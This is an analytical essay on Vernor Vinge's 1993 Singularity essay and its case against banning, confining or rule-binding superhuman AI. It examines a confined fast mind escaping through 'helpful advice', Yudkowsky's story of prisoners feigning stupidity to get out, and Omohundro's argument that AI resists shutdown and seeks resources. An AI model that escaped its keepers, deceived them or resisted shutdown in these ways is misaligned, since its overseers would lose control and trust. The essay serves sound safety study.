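# Containment and Intelligence Amplification in Vernor Vinge's 1993 Singularity Essay

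## What did Vinge argue in 1993, and whom was he answering?

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by Vernor Vinge, is a short essay on the prospect of smarter-than-human minds. Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event the Singularity, a term now in general use.

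The essay is famous for its forecast, but Vinge also discussed safety in a few paragraphs. He argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was possible, that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up, and that rules strict enough to make such a machine safe would also make it inferior to machines without them. He then turned to intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising the intelligence of people, or of people working with machines, instead of building a separate artificial mind.

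Vinge was responding to two earlier writers. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that would outdo people at every intellectual task and be the last invention they needed to make, as long as it stayed docile. In 1986 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, and Vinge credited him with the idea that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely.

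### The symposium and the two texts

Vinge wrote the essay for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers explain that they chose four keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two fields: Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the Mars researcher Carol Stoker and Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality. The organisers wanted speculation, and Vinge's essay suits the occasion. He wrote conversationally, relied more on analogies than on data, and listed novels and magazine stories among his sources.

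A second version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. Stewart Brand, who guest-edited an issue of the magazine, had asked Vinge for a piece on the subject, and Vinge revised his NASA paper in response. In his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), Brand wrote that the idea had haunted him since he read it in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986).

Most of Vinge's changes for the magazine are cuts and polish, but a few affect the argument about confinement. In the NASA text he credited Drexler with two safeguards, rules and physical confinement, but in *Technological Singularity* he credited him only with confinement. He also replaced the "helpful advice" that a prisoner uses to get free of its keepers with just "a way to escape". The NASA wording better explains how the prisoner could escape, because the keepers want the advice and cannot refuse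 it without giving up their reason for having the machine. In the body of the magazine text, Vinge no longer named Asimov's Laws, the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction, though he kept the point about built-in rules.

### Four routes and a runaway

Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
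- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between computer and user might become so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since the failure of one would leave the others open. Having several routes also matters for safety, though he did not explain why. Confinement is a plan for a machine that is separate from people, and it is hard to see what it would mean to confine a network whose users are part of the mind.

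Vinge based his forecast mostly on hardware. The first three routes depend on better computers, and he extrapolated from decades of steady improvement in computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

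Vinge acknowledged that estimates of the brain's computing power were very uncertain. At a workshop held by the Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than biologists generally believed, which could mean that computers fell short by a factor of ten billion. The two minority estimates differ by a factor of ten million. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a common rule of thumb, covering that difference takes about thirty-five years, longer than Vinge's whole window from 2005 to 2030. His dates are therefore better read as a statement of what would have surprised him than as the result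 of a calculation. He also expected the software to be difficult, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had far exceeded the brain's power.

Vinge said what would count against his prediction. If the pessimists about neurons were right, or if Roger Penrose and John Searle's philosophical arguments against machine minds were sound, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. People would then have very powerful computers, but no machine mind would ever emerge. They would probably think of it as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

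Vinge used "singularity" for what follows the creation of a superhuman mind, when "our models must be discarded" because they lose their predictive power. He expected technical progress to speed up once something more intelligent than humans drove it, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include creating still more intelligent minds at still shorter intervals. He compared this change to evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a mind that could run the same simulations at much higher speed would differ from humans roughly as humans differ from other animals.

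The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in history, according to a tribute by his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. Vinge acknowledged this precedent but thought von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

Vinge also predicted that the arrival of superhuman intelligence would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. Vinge did not make the connection, but this counts against confinement in practice, because a laboratory that does not expect a superhuman mind has no particular reason to have built a way to confine one.

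### Good's docile machine

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described the runaway in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Vinge quoted its best-known passage, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

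Good's proviso requires the machine to tell its builders how to control it, so they need not know beforehand. But a machine that answers honestly and lets its owners act on the answer is already under control in the respect that matters most. The machine therefore has to be docile before it is asked, and the passage gives no method for making it so.

Vinge thought that Good had described runaway machine intelligence but had stopped short of its most disturbing consequences. He replied that such a machine would no more be humanity's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison is persuasive about ability, since a chimpanzee cannot direct a human's work or follow a human plan closely enough to notice if the plan would harm it. It is less persuasive as an argument that a docile machine is impossible, because rabbits did not design humans, whereas the people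 who build a machine have at least some influence over what it pursues. The comparison does show that docility could not come from the owners' superior strength or understanding, since they would have neither.

Vinge made a better case against Good's proviso in the symposium's panel discussion, which NASA printed in the proceedings. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. Vinge answered that one might have to weaken the word "design", because nobody could do it if designing meant understanding the product as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But he said the developers of the largest computer systems were moving to a different way of working, in which they let existing tools generate partial solutions, kept what worked and did more of it. The makers would not understand the resulting creature, even if it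 had only human intelligence, and Vinge added that the same is true of anyone who has children. Moravec agreed and gave the example of robotics programs that tuned several thousand settings by themselves and already did better than programs engineers had coded by hand. Builders who did not understand their machine could not easily tell whether its instructions for controlling it were true.

Vinge was also interested in Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He remembered it from the 1960s but could not trace the source. The rule would give a superhuman mind a reason to be kind, since it might one day meet something greater. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and admitted that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains. He left it out of the magazine version.

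### Why Vinge thought a ban would fail

Vinge quickly dismissed the idea that people might agree not to build the machine because of the danger, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbade one by law or custom would only let a rival get it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

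His evidence is thin. The only prohibition he mentioned is fictional, the law in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against building a machine in the form of a human mind. He discussed no real treaty or moratorium. He also assumed, without saying so, that rivals can make progress unnoticed or that nobody is strong enough to stop them once they are noticed. How far that is true depends on what the work requires. A project that needs enormous, conspicuous factories is easier to police than one that needs a few people with ordinary computers.

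Vinge's claim is strongest for small steps. He wrote of "every advance in automation" and expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work on the way to the Singularity. Each step is useful in itself and looks much like the one before. To impose a ban, a government would have to decide at what point profitable improvements become forbidden, then enforce that limit against everyone making money just short of it.

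"If it can happen, it will" is also ambiguous about time, because it is compatible with a ban that holds for fifty years and then breaks. Such a ban would have made the forecast of 2005 to 2030 wrong without refuting the general claim. It might still have been worthwhile, since people could have used the time to look for better safeguards. Vinge did not consider delay as a separate aim.

In the panel discussion, Vinge extended his point about competition to the machines themselves. Moravec had said that intelligent machines would spend their existence competing with one another, and that humans would be "out of the game". Krueger objected that computers do not obviously share human drives, and suspected that they would cooperate unless somebody programmed them to compete. According to the transcript in NASA's proceedings, Vinge replied that the first successful robots would likely be ones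 whose creators had a motive to make them competitive. On this view, the same rivalry that makes a ban fail would also shape the character of the machines people build.

The same premise supports his objection to built-in rules, which is that developers who leave them out gain an advantage over those who keep them. A reader who thinks governments or companies can coordinate will therefore doubt two of Vinge's conclusions. His objection to physical confinement does not depend on competition, because it concerns a single machine and its keepers.

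### From confinement to amplification

Vinge then considered confinement as the next hope if the Singularity could not be prevented. He called it "intrinsically impractical" and supported this with a thought experiment about a fast-thinking prisoner shut in a house. He then asked how bad a world after the Singularity could be. Human extinction was one possibility, but he was not sure it was the most frightening. He pointed to the different ways people treat animals, and imagined minds of human quality working as components in larger systems. Some of these components would be so single-minded that people in his time would have put them in a mental hospital.

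Vinge had described the Singularity as inevitable, but he then qualified this. He wrote that people start the process and that even the largest avalanche begins with small things, so people have some freedom to set the initial conditions, although it may be unclear which action is the right one. He then introduced intelligence amplification as another path to the Singularity, never as a way to avoid it. He thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI. He had also hoped to find it clearly safer, but he ended unsure, writing that some of the proposals were a little frightening on their face.

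The essay closes with the best outcome Vinge could imagine, in which humans become their own successors. Even this disturbed him, because minds that can copy themselves, merge, and grow or shrink to fit a problem would no longer be persons in the familiar sense. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, stable minds that communicate through narrow channels such as speech.

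### What Drexler had proposed

*Engines of Creation* is mainly about molecular nanotechnology. Its central device is the assembler, a molecule-sized machine that would build objects by positioning atoms and molecules. An assembler that can copy itself is a replicator, and replicators that escaped could multiply and do enormous damage. The book also discusses artificial intelligence, because it would speed up the design of such devices and because Drexler saw it as a danger in its own right.

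In chapter 11, Drexler offered different remedies for the two. For assemblers, he proposed sealed laboratories where researchers would experiment inside a container that lets out information but not hardware. The public would have a chance to review designs before anyone released a device. Drexler remarked that assemblers have no intelligence, and his proposal relies heavily on this because it means that nothing inside the container is trying to escape.

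For AI, Drexler relied on methods that engineers use to get dependable results from undependable parts. One is redundancy, or having more components than the task needs, so that the whole survives if a few fail. Redundancy alone does not protect against a design mistake, because identical copies fail in identical ways, so he added diversity, meaning several systems designed by different people in different ways. The AI systems would then check one another's work. Safety would come from the group, much as a court or a scientific journal can be more reliable than any one of its members.

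Vinge's summary in the NASA text combines these. He wrote that Drexler believed people could constrain superhuman devices with rules or confine them physically, and so examine and use their results safely. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". He cited Drexler's book without a page number, although he gave one for Stent.

The book supports part of this reading. Drexler expected superhuman machine intelligence, regarded it as dangerous, and thought that people could safely get useful work from it. Chapter 5, on thinking machines, gives some support to the phrase about examining results. Drexler distinguished "technical AI", which does engineering design, from "social AI", which deals with people and might pass for one of them, and engineers can inspect a design before they build it. But the chapter is chiefly about how such systems would speed up technology,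 not how to confine them. Chapter 12 is about strategy among nations, and the containment it discusses is mainly of replicators. Drexler argued there that suppressing the new technologies in one country would hand them to others, which is very close to Vinge's own view of prohibition. Drexler favoured cooperative development and "active shields", automated defences that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as the immune system hunts down germs.

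At least one reader of the time took the book that way. An editorial in the home-computer magazine COMPUTE! (1987) described the second half of *Engines of Creation* as an exploration of strategies to contain the power of nanotechnology.

"Drexlerian confinement", as Vinge called it, therefore seems to combine the walls from Drexler's treatment of assemblers with the superhuman mind from his treatment of AI. Vinge's attribution of built-in rules to Drexler has the least support, since a set of machines that check each other differs from a rule built into one machine's mind. Vinge may have noticed this, because he no longer credited Drexler with rules in the magazine version, though he did not explain the change.

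Because of this mismatch, Vinge's objections are strong against using Drexler's sealed laboratory unchanged for AI, but they don't address what Drexler actually proposed for AI. Drexler trusted the seal because there was no intelligence inside, and a superhuman mind would remove that reason. For AI, he proposed using several artificial minds of different design, each as quick as the others and each set to find fault with the rest. Vinge imagined a single confined machine with human guards and did not discuss this arrangement. He could have replied, though he did not in the essay, that the machines might have common interests against their owners. He could also have cited the suspicion Krueger voiced in front of him at the symposium that computers would simply cooperate, which would be a problem for a scheme that depends on their checking each other.

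Drexler and Vinge both imagined machines that think a million times faster than people. Drexler inferred that such a machine would have more time to reconsider and catch its own mistakes, while Vinge inferred that a confined one would have more time to work out how to escape. Each inference is sound if one grants the writer's assumption about the machine's aims. They therefore disagreed more about motive than about speed. Vinge offered no separate argument about motive, but asked readers to imagine themselves locked in and relied on them to supply the wish to escape.

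## Why did Vinge think a confined superhuman mind would get free?

*The Coming Technological Singularity* argues against physical confinement with a thought experiment. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with only limited data access to the outside and to their "masters", who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that, over years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

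The word "incidentally" matters because the advice may be perfectly good. Suppose the keepers ask for a better control system for a power station. The prisoner designs one that works as promised but also connects the prisoner to machinery outside. The keepers build it and so free the prisoner themselves. Thicker walls would not help, because the prisoner escapes by giving advice, which is the one channel the keepers opened on purpose.

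Vinge left most of his premises unstated. The argument needs at least these:

- The keepers want useful output from the machine.
- They act on what it tells them.
- The machine wants to leave, or wants something it can get only by leaving.
- The keepers cannot reliably tell safe advice from harmful advice.
- Enough time to think can make up for the tools, helpers and information that a prisoner lacks.

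There is little dispute that the keepers want advice. The open questions are how much thinking time helps the machine, whether the keepers can protect themselves by judging what it tells them, and whether it would want to escape.

### What a million-fold difference in speed amounts to

A million seconds is about eleven and a half days, and the rest follows from that.

| Time outside | Time for the prisoner |
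|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 158 seconds | 5 years |
| 30 minutes | 57 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,000 years |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* mistakenly says that a mind running a million times faster than normal would do more than 31 years of human thinking per second. That would take a speed-up of about a billion.

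By the same arithmetic, the "period of years" in Vinge's thought experiment leaves time for barely one exchange with the keepers. If the period is five years for the prisoner, it is 158 seconds for them. At 240 words a minute, a keeper can read about 630 words in that time, a little over a page, with no time left to answer. The prisoner waits almost three days for the keeper to read each word, and more than seventeen days for each word of a reply typed at forty words a minute.

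A defender can point out that Vinge gave the prisoner years to *come up with* the advice, and did not say that the keepers would finish acting on it within those years. On that reading, the prisoner spends five years composing a single message. It has to work the first time, on readers the prisoner knows only through limited data, and the prisoner cannot adjust it after seeing how they react. The limit of 630 words would matter less if the message were a computer program or a blueprint, because the keepers might run or build it without reading every line. Confinement would then fail because the keepers trusted something they had not checked, rather than because the prisoner persuaded them.

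The alternative is a conversation, which would take far more of the prisoner's time than a few years. If a keeper needs ten minutes to read and answer a message, the prisoner waits nineteen years for each reply. An eight-hour working day allows forty-eight exchanges, and three weeks of such days allow about a thousand. That is enough for a patient manipulator to learn what the keepers care about and try one approach after another, but it would have to keep the same purpose for 57,000 years, roughly ten times as long as writing has existed.

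*That Alien Message* (2008), a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how much the time needed to escape depends on the keepers. In the story, humanity is the fast mind, confined to a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens. The humans work out the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and persuade the aliens to connect them to a network. This takes thirty alien minutes. The whole escape takes three alien days, which is half a billion years for the humans.

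Those numbers imply a speed-up of about sixty billion, or sixty thousand times the one Vinge assumed. At Vinge's rate, the thirty minutes of persuasion would last 57 years for the prisoners, and the three days would last more than 8,000. Yudkowsky could give his prisoners as much time as the plot required. Unlike Vinge's prisoner, who is alone in the house, they are also a population, in which new people are born to carry out plans that others made ages before.

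### Whether thinking can replace facts

A confined mind with centuries to think still has only the information that has reached it. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the economics and risks of faster computing, explained why speed can make this worse. If a signal delivers energy at a rate *I* and a sensor samples it *f* times a second, each sample receives only *I/f*. As sampling gets faster, each sample contains less signal and random noise dominates. The world is therefore "dim and noisy" to a very fast observer. It is also sluggish, because a physical device takes many of the observer's computing cycles to respond to a command. Sandberg warned that fast decisions are not necessarily better, since they may rest on very little data.

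The prisoner in Vinge's house would also have to wait for data. Because it thinks a million times faster than its captors, a line that carries a million bits a second, fast by the standards of 1993, would deliver one bit per second of the prisoner's time. The prisoner could study each bit at length, but it could not make the next one arrive sooner.

Writers disagree about how far a mind can make up for scarce data by studying it more closely. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argued that people extract far less information from their observations than those observations contain. He claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, at least as one of several hypotheses. The blogger titotal challenged this in 2023 in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. In the forum discussion of that essay,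 a sceptic pointed out that Newton's law of gravity takes far fewer symbols to write down than Einstein's equations and does not require curved spacetime. A reasoner who preferred simple explanations would have no reason to choose general relativity based on a few frames that fit both theories.

Physics is probably the easier half of what the prisoner must learn, because its laws are the same inside the house as outside. The prisoner also needs particular facts that nobody can derive from general principles, such as who reads the messages, what that person is afraid of, and what equipment the building contains. The prisoner will learn some of these anyway, since every question the keepers ask reveals something about what they want and what they don't know. The thought experiment also does not specify how much the prisoner knew before being confined. A machine whose builders had given it a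 large amount of human writing would start with a detailed picture of people in general, though not necessarily of its own keepers.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares later conceded part of the point about speed. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* with a comparison to shopping. Someone rides a horse to the shop and back, which takes two hours, and spends one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the trip still takes over an hour. Similarly, minds that think a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would have to wait for experimental results.

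They then listed ways a clever reasoner could wait less: notice that existing observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, run many cheap tests in parallel, build devices that do experiments faster, or design something that works whichever theory turns out to be true. This is a reasonable reply for a civilisation of free minds with laboratories, but most of the list is unavailable to a confined mind, which cannot run tests or build devices itself. It could still reread old data and design for uncertainty, but its thinking time would make up for missing resources most effectively if it could get its keepers to run tests with theirs.

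The economist Robin Hanson had raised a broader doubt in a 1998 email discussion of the Singularity, to which Vinge replied (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hanson observed that computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of economic progress. The comparison is loose, because those computers were not minds, but it suggests that a million-fold gain in speed need not bring anything like a million-fold gain in results.

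### Keepers who say no

If the machine can escape only by giving advice, its keepers could confine it by strictly refusing to act on anything they do not understand. Nothing in the thought experiment prevents this. But they built the machine to get answers they could not find themselves, and they would have to reject many of those answers because they could not follow them.

How much the keepers lose by refusing to act on the machine's answers depends on the question. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If the keepers ask for the prime factors of a very large number, they can multiply the factors together to check the result without trusting the machine. If they ask how to run an economy or treat a new disease, they may not learn whether the advice was safe until they have followed it. Strict keepers would therefore get many answers to mathematical problems but little of the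 advice they wanted a superhuman mind for. This trade-off is a good reason for Vinge to have called confinement "intrinsically impractical" rather than impossible.

Keepers may also find it hard to stay strict, even if the machine never tries to trick them. According to MIRI, whatever goal the builders gave the machine, it could pursue that goal better with access to the internet and other resources, so they would be strongly tempted to let it out. Keepers who have seen ten pieces of its advice succeed may relax the rules for the eleventh.

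The keepers of a computer, however, can halt it while they read, an option that the story of the house leaves out. The machine then does not gain three days for every word, and the keepers can spend a month on a blueprint without giving the prisoner 80,000 years to prepare the next one. Sandberg described the danger of "cybernetic gaps", in which computation runs so far ahead of its controllers that they cannot keep track of it. Halting the machine closes that gap for as long as the keepers are willing to give up its speed, but it does not make a difficult blueprint any easier to judge.

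The keepers also do not have to understand the prisoner fully to be wary of it. In the 1998 discussion, the programmer Hal Finney objected to the common comparison between people facing a superhuman mind and insects facing people. He wrote that insects do predict some human behaviour in the terms that matter to them. A butterfly, for example, avoids large animals, including humans with nets. People might likewise draw simple and correct conclusions about a mind far beyond them. One such conclusion would be that a prisoner may try to leave. This gives the keepers a reason to distrust all advice but no way to tell which advice is harmful.

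### Weak and strong superhumanity

The prisoner in the house is an ordinary human mind running very fast, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". By contrast, he thought "strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster mind of human quality. He found it hard to say what it would be like, but thought the difference was profound.

Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. He expected that a thousand years of a dog's life would not add up to any human insight. In the NASA text he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. On this view, speed lets a mind go further in directions it can already take, but it needs a different structure to become a different kind of mind.

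The intuition is appealing but open to question. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a forum thread about a debate between the two men, a commenter responded to Yudkowsky's equation of eight hours of outside time with 2,500 years of thought. The commenter asked whether it is completely obvious that 2,500 years of chimpanzee thinking would produce nothing interesting or dangerous. The commenter acknowledged that chimpanzees have not achieved much in the last 2,500 years, but suggested that human ancestors had needed only a little extra capacity, and enough time, for that capacity to matter a great deal. If so, the line between faster and better thinking is less sharp than the dog example suggests.

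Vinge wrote that a weakly superhuman mind "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time." The closest he came to explaining this was in a passage on immortality near the end of the essay, where he argued that a mind has to keep growing if it is to live forever. Within a few thousand years, he thought, an unchanging mind would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. He named Larry Niven's story "The Ethics of Madness" as the most chilling picture of this he had seen. The burnout therefore seems to come from the mind running out of new thoughts, not from its hardware wearing out.

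The two remarks do not agree very well on timing. At a million-fold speed-up, three thousand years pass in about 26 hours, so the mind would become a tape loop by the second day, not after a few weeks. Isolation might hasten the decline, since the prisoner waits years for each reply. Both figures are guesses for which Vinge offered no evidence, but even the shorter one leaves a great deal of time to prepare a single message. It leaves much less for a conversation, since two eight-hour days allow only about a hundred ten-minute exchanges.

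Burn-out also gives the keepers an option that Vinge did not discuss. If a fast human mind decays within weeks, they can collect its advice and wait until it has gone before they act on any of it. By then, the mind could no longer benefit from being freed. The keepers would lose the chance to ask follow-up questions, though, and a design that frees some other machine could still do harm.

Vinge returned to the distinction in the 1998 discussion with Finney and colleagues. He said that the most conservative form of uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, would give only weak superhumanity, as owners increased the clock rate. Outsiders would see a form of superhumanity, but the uploaded people "would not become much greater within themselves", and even immortality would be limited by the original blueprint. Three days later he estimated that the change he had in mind was as large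 as the one between a chimpanzee and a human, or a goldfish and a human.

Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, and he thought the strong kind gave the best guide to the world after the Singularity. Yet his only argument against physical confinement uses a prisoner of the weak kind. He presumably meant that if a merely fast mind could get out, a better one certainly could. This reasoning holds as long as the strong mind can do everything the weak one can and has at least as much time. But Vinge defined the strong kind by its quality, and a mind could be better than a human's without being a million times faster. If such a mind escaped, it would do so by seeing possibilities its keepers had missed, and his calculation about years and seconds would be mostly irrelevant.

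A weakly superhuman prisoner produces plans of human quality, so a team of experts could in principle understand any of them given enough time, though they would struggle to keep up. With a strongly superhuman prisoner, more time may not help, just as an extra month wouldn't help a dog follow a chess game. The premise that keepers cannot tell safe advice from harmful advice is therefore much stronger in this case. But human readers can no longer check the argument by imagining what they would do in the prisoner's place, and the story of the house was convincing because they could.

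Vinge annotated the essay in 2003, and a later anthology reprinted it with his notes. In them he gave what he then considered the strongest argument against the Singularity, that engineers might never learn to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He summarised this in a half-serious law that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under such a law, going from a thousand times the hardware power to a million times adds no more than the first thousandfold increase did. Vinge added nothing to the paragraph on confinement and did not apply the law to a confined mind. But if anything like it is true of minds, a machine with a million times the hardware would be much less formidable than its hardware would lead one to expect.

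### Would the machine want to leave?

Vinge left his readers to assume that a confined superhuman mind would want to get out. He came closest to arguing for this when he denied that a superhuman machine would be humanity's tool, but a mind that is nobody's tool could still be content in confinement. Later in the essay he allowed that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with humanity's evolutionary past, which is some reason not to assume it would feel as a human prisoner does.

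Yudkowsky described this sort of gap in a 2006 passage that LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* quotes. In his example, someone concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. This goes from what a mind could do to what will happen "without considering the necessary intermediate of motive." Yudkowsky regards superhuman AI as extremely dangerous, so he did not mean the point as reassurance. The thought experiment of the house has the same gap, because it shows that a prisoner could escape and infers that a machine would.

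About fifteen years after Vinge's essay, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", even if their goals were harmless. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. The drives include self-improvement, self-protection, and acquiring resources. In the published paper, Omohundro (2008) described a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

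A robot that is switched off wins no more games, so staying on serves its purpose, and more computing power would help it play better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the argument by arguing that many different final goals share the same intermediate steps, so one can predict some of what a very capable agent will seek without knowing its final goal. If most of the useful resources are outside the house, leaving is one of those steps. This supplies the missing premise without assuming human motives such as resentment or fear of death.

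The simplest way to resist the argument is to find goals that do not have the predicted effect. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Few people would pay for a machine with such odd goals, but they show that the drives follow from most goals and not from intelligence itself. Even if nearly all possible goals would give a machine reason to escape, engineers do not choose goals at random, and they might succeed in picking one of the exceptions.

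A deeper objection is that Omohundro's reasoning applies to a particular kind of system, an agent that cares about the long-term state of the world and ranks plans by how well they bring that state about. A machine that works on the question it is given, and places no value on what happens afterwards, has much less to gain from freedom. Myron Krueger's remark at the 1993 symposium that computers do not obviously share human drives supports this objection. Omohundro could reply that the drives he described are not human ones, and that people will want machines that pursue long-term aims because such machines are more useful. That reply is plausible, but it relies on a prediction about what people will build, so the argument no longer covers every AI design.

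Even a machine that values resources may decide to stay. Its keepers might notice an escape attempt and shut it down, which gives it a reason not to try. If they already supply the electricity and computers it needs for its task, it might do better by cooperating. The motive to escape grows with the ability to do it, because an attempt is more worthwhile when it is more likely to succeed. The good behavior of a machine that expects to be caught is therefore poor evidence of how a more capable one would behave.

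MIRI warns against expecting machines to have human motivations, but it makes an exception for emulations of human brains. An uploaded person shut in a computer would probably want to get out for the same reasons as the reader in the house. Running fast would make that person only weakly superhuman, so the guards could in principle understand their plans, and Vinge estimated that such a mind would burn out within weeks. A strongly superhuman machine would be much harder to hold, but the case for expecting it to want to leave depends on an argument like Omohundro's and on what its builders made it want. Vinge's example assumes that it would share the uploaded person's motive.

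Omohundro wrote that the drives appear unless someone counteracts them, so the builders could try to make a machine that does not want to escape, or one that wants its keepers to remain in charge. Confinement would then matter much less, because safety would depend on the design of the machine's mind. Vinge had a separate objection to relying on that design.

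## Why did Vinge doubt that rules built into the machine would work?

The best-known rules built into a machine's mind come from fiction. Isaac Asimov had tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, and in 1940 he and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, worked out three laws for the robots in his own stories. All three first appeared together in "Runaround" (1942):

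1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws.

Asimov's fictional engineers build the laws into the robot's brain, so that a robot is physically unable to disobey them.

Vinge criticised the idea in a single sentence, saying he thought that rules "strict enough to be safe" would produce a device clearly less able than "the unfettered versions", and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. A developer who loosened the rules to keep up with rivals would also have a dangerous machine.

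On Vinge's argument, even if a machine never got around its rules, somebody else would build unsafe machines and people would end up living with them. The argument assumes that making a machine safe makes it less capable, and that less capable machines lose out to competitors. Vinge gave no evidence for either assumption.

In the magazine version, Vinge wrote of rules strict enough to be "effective" instead of "safe", which is a bolder claim. A rule can be effective at preventing one particular thing without making the whole machine safe, so the revised sentence implies that even modest rules, if they work, make a machine clearly inferior.

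### The willing slave and the safe wish

Even so, Vinge called Asimov's dream a wonderful one. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could satisfy the owner's every "safe wish" and still have 99.9% of its time free, since it would need only a thousandth of its day to do a day's human work. He pictured a universe that people never really understood, filled with benevolent gods.

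Vinge added "(whatever that means)" after "safe wish". A wish for cheap and plentiful energy sounds safe, but somebody could use the energy in a weapon. To tell which wishes are safe, the slave would have to foresee their consequences and decide which of them count as harm. A slave that granted only wishes it could prove harmless would refuse most of what its owner wanted. If it used its own judgement instead, the owner would be relying on that judgement more than on any rule.

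Vinge wrote that one of his wishes might be to become one of the gods, but he didn't ask whether that wish would be safe. Granting it would create a superhuman mind with a human past and no built-in rules. A slave bound by strict rules would presumably have to refuse, though one with looser rules might grant it.

The willing slave also raises a moral doubt. *Superintelligence 14*, the notes and comments from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), includes the question of why engineering a mind to serve people is any less unsavoury than genetically modifying some humans to be cheerful slaves. One participant answered that it would be worse to create a mind that does not want to serve and then force it to. By that reasoning, Asimov's robots are at least better off than the prisoner in Vinge's house.

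### The commoner objection to Asimov's Laws

Critics of the Laws more often object that words such as "harm" and "human" are ambiguous, and that the Laws can conflict. Asimov raised these problems first, because he needed them for his plots. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a pool that turns out to be dangerous to it. Because the robot was expensive, its makers have strengthened its Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. It approaches the pool to obey the order, retreats to protect itself, and ends up running in circles at the distance where the two Laws balance. It stops only when a man risks his life nearby, which triggers the First Law.

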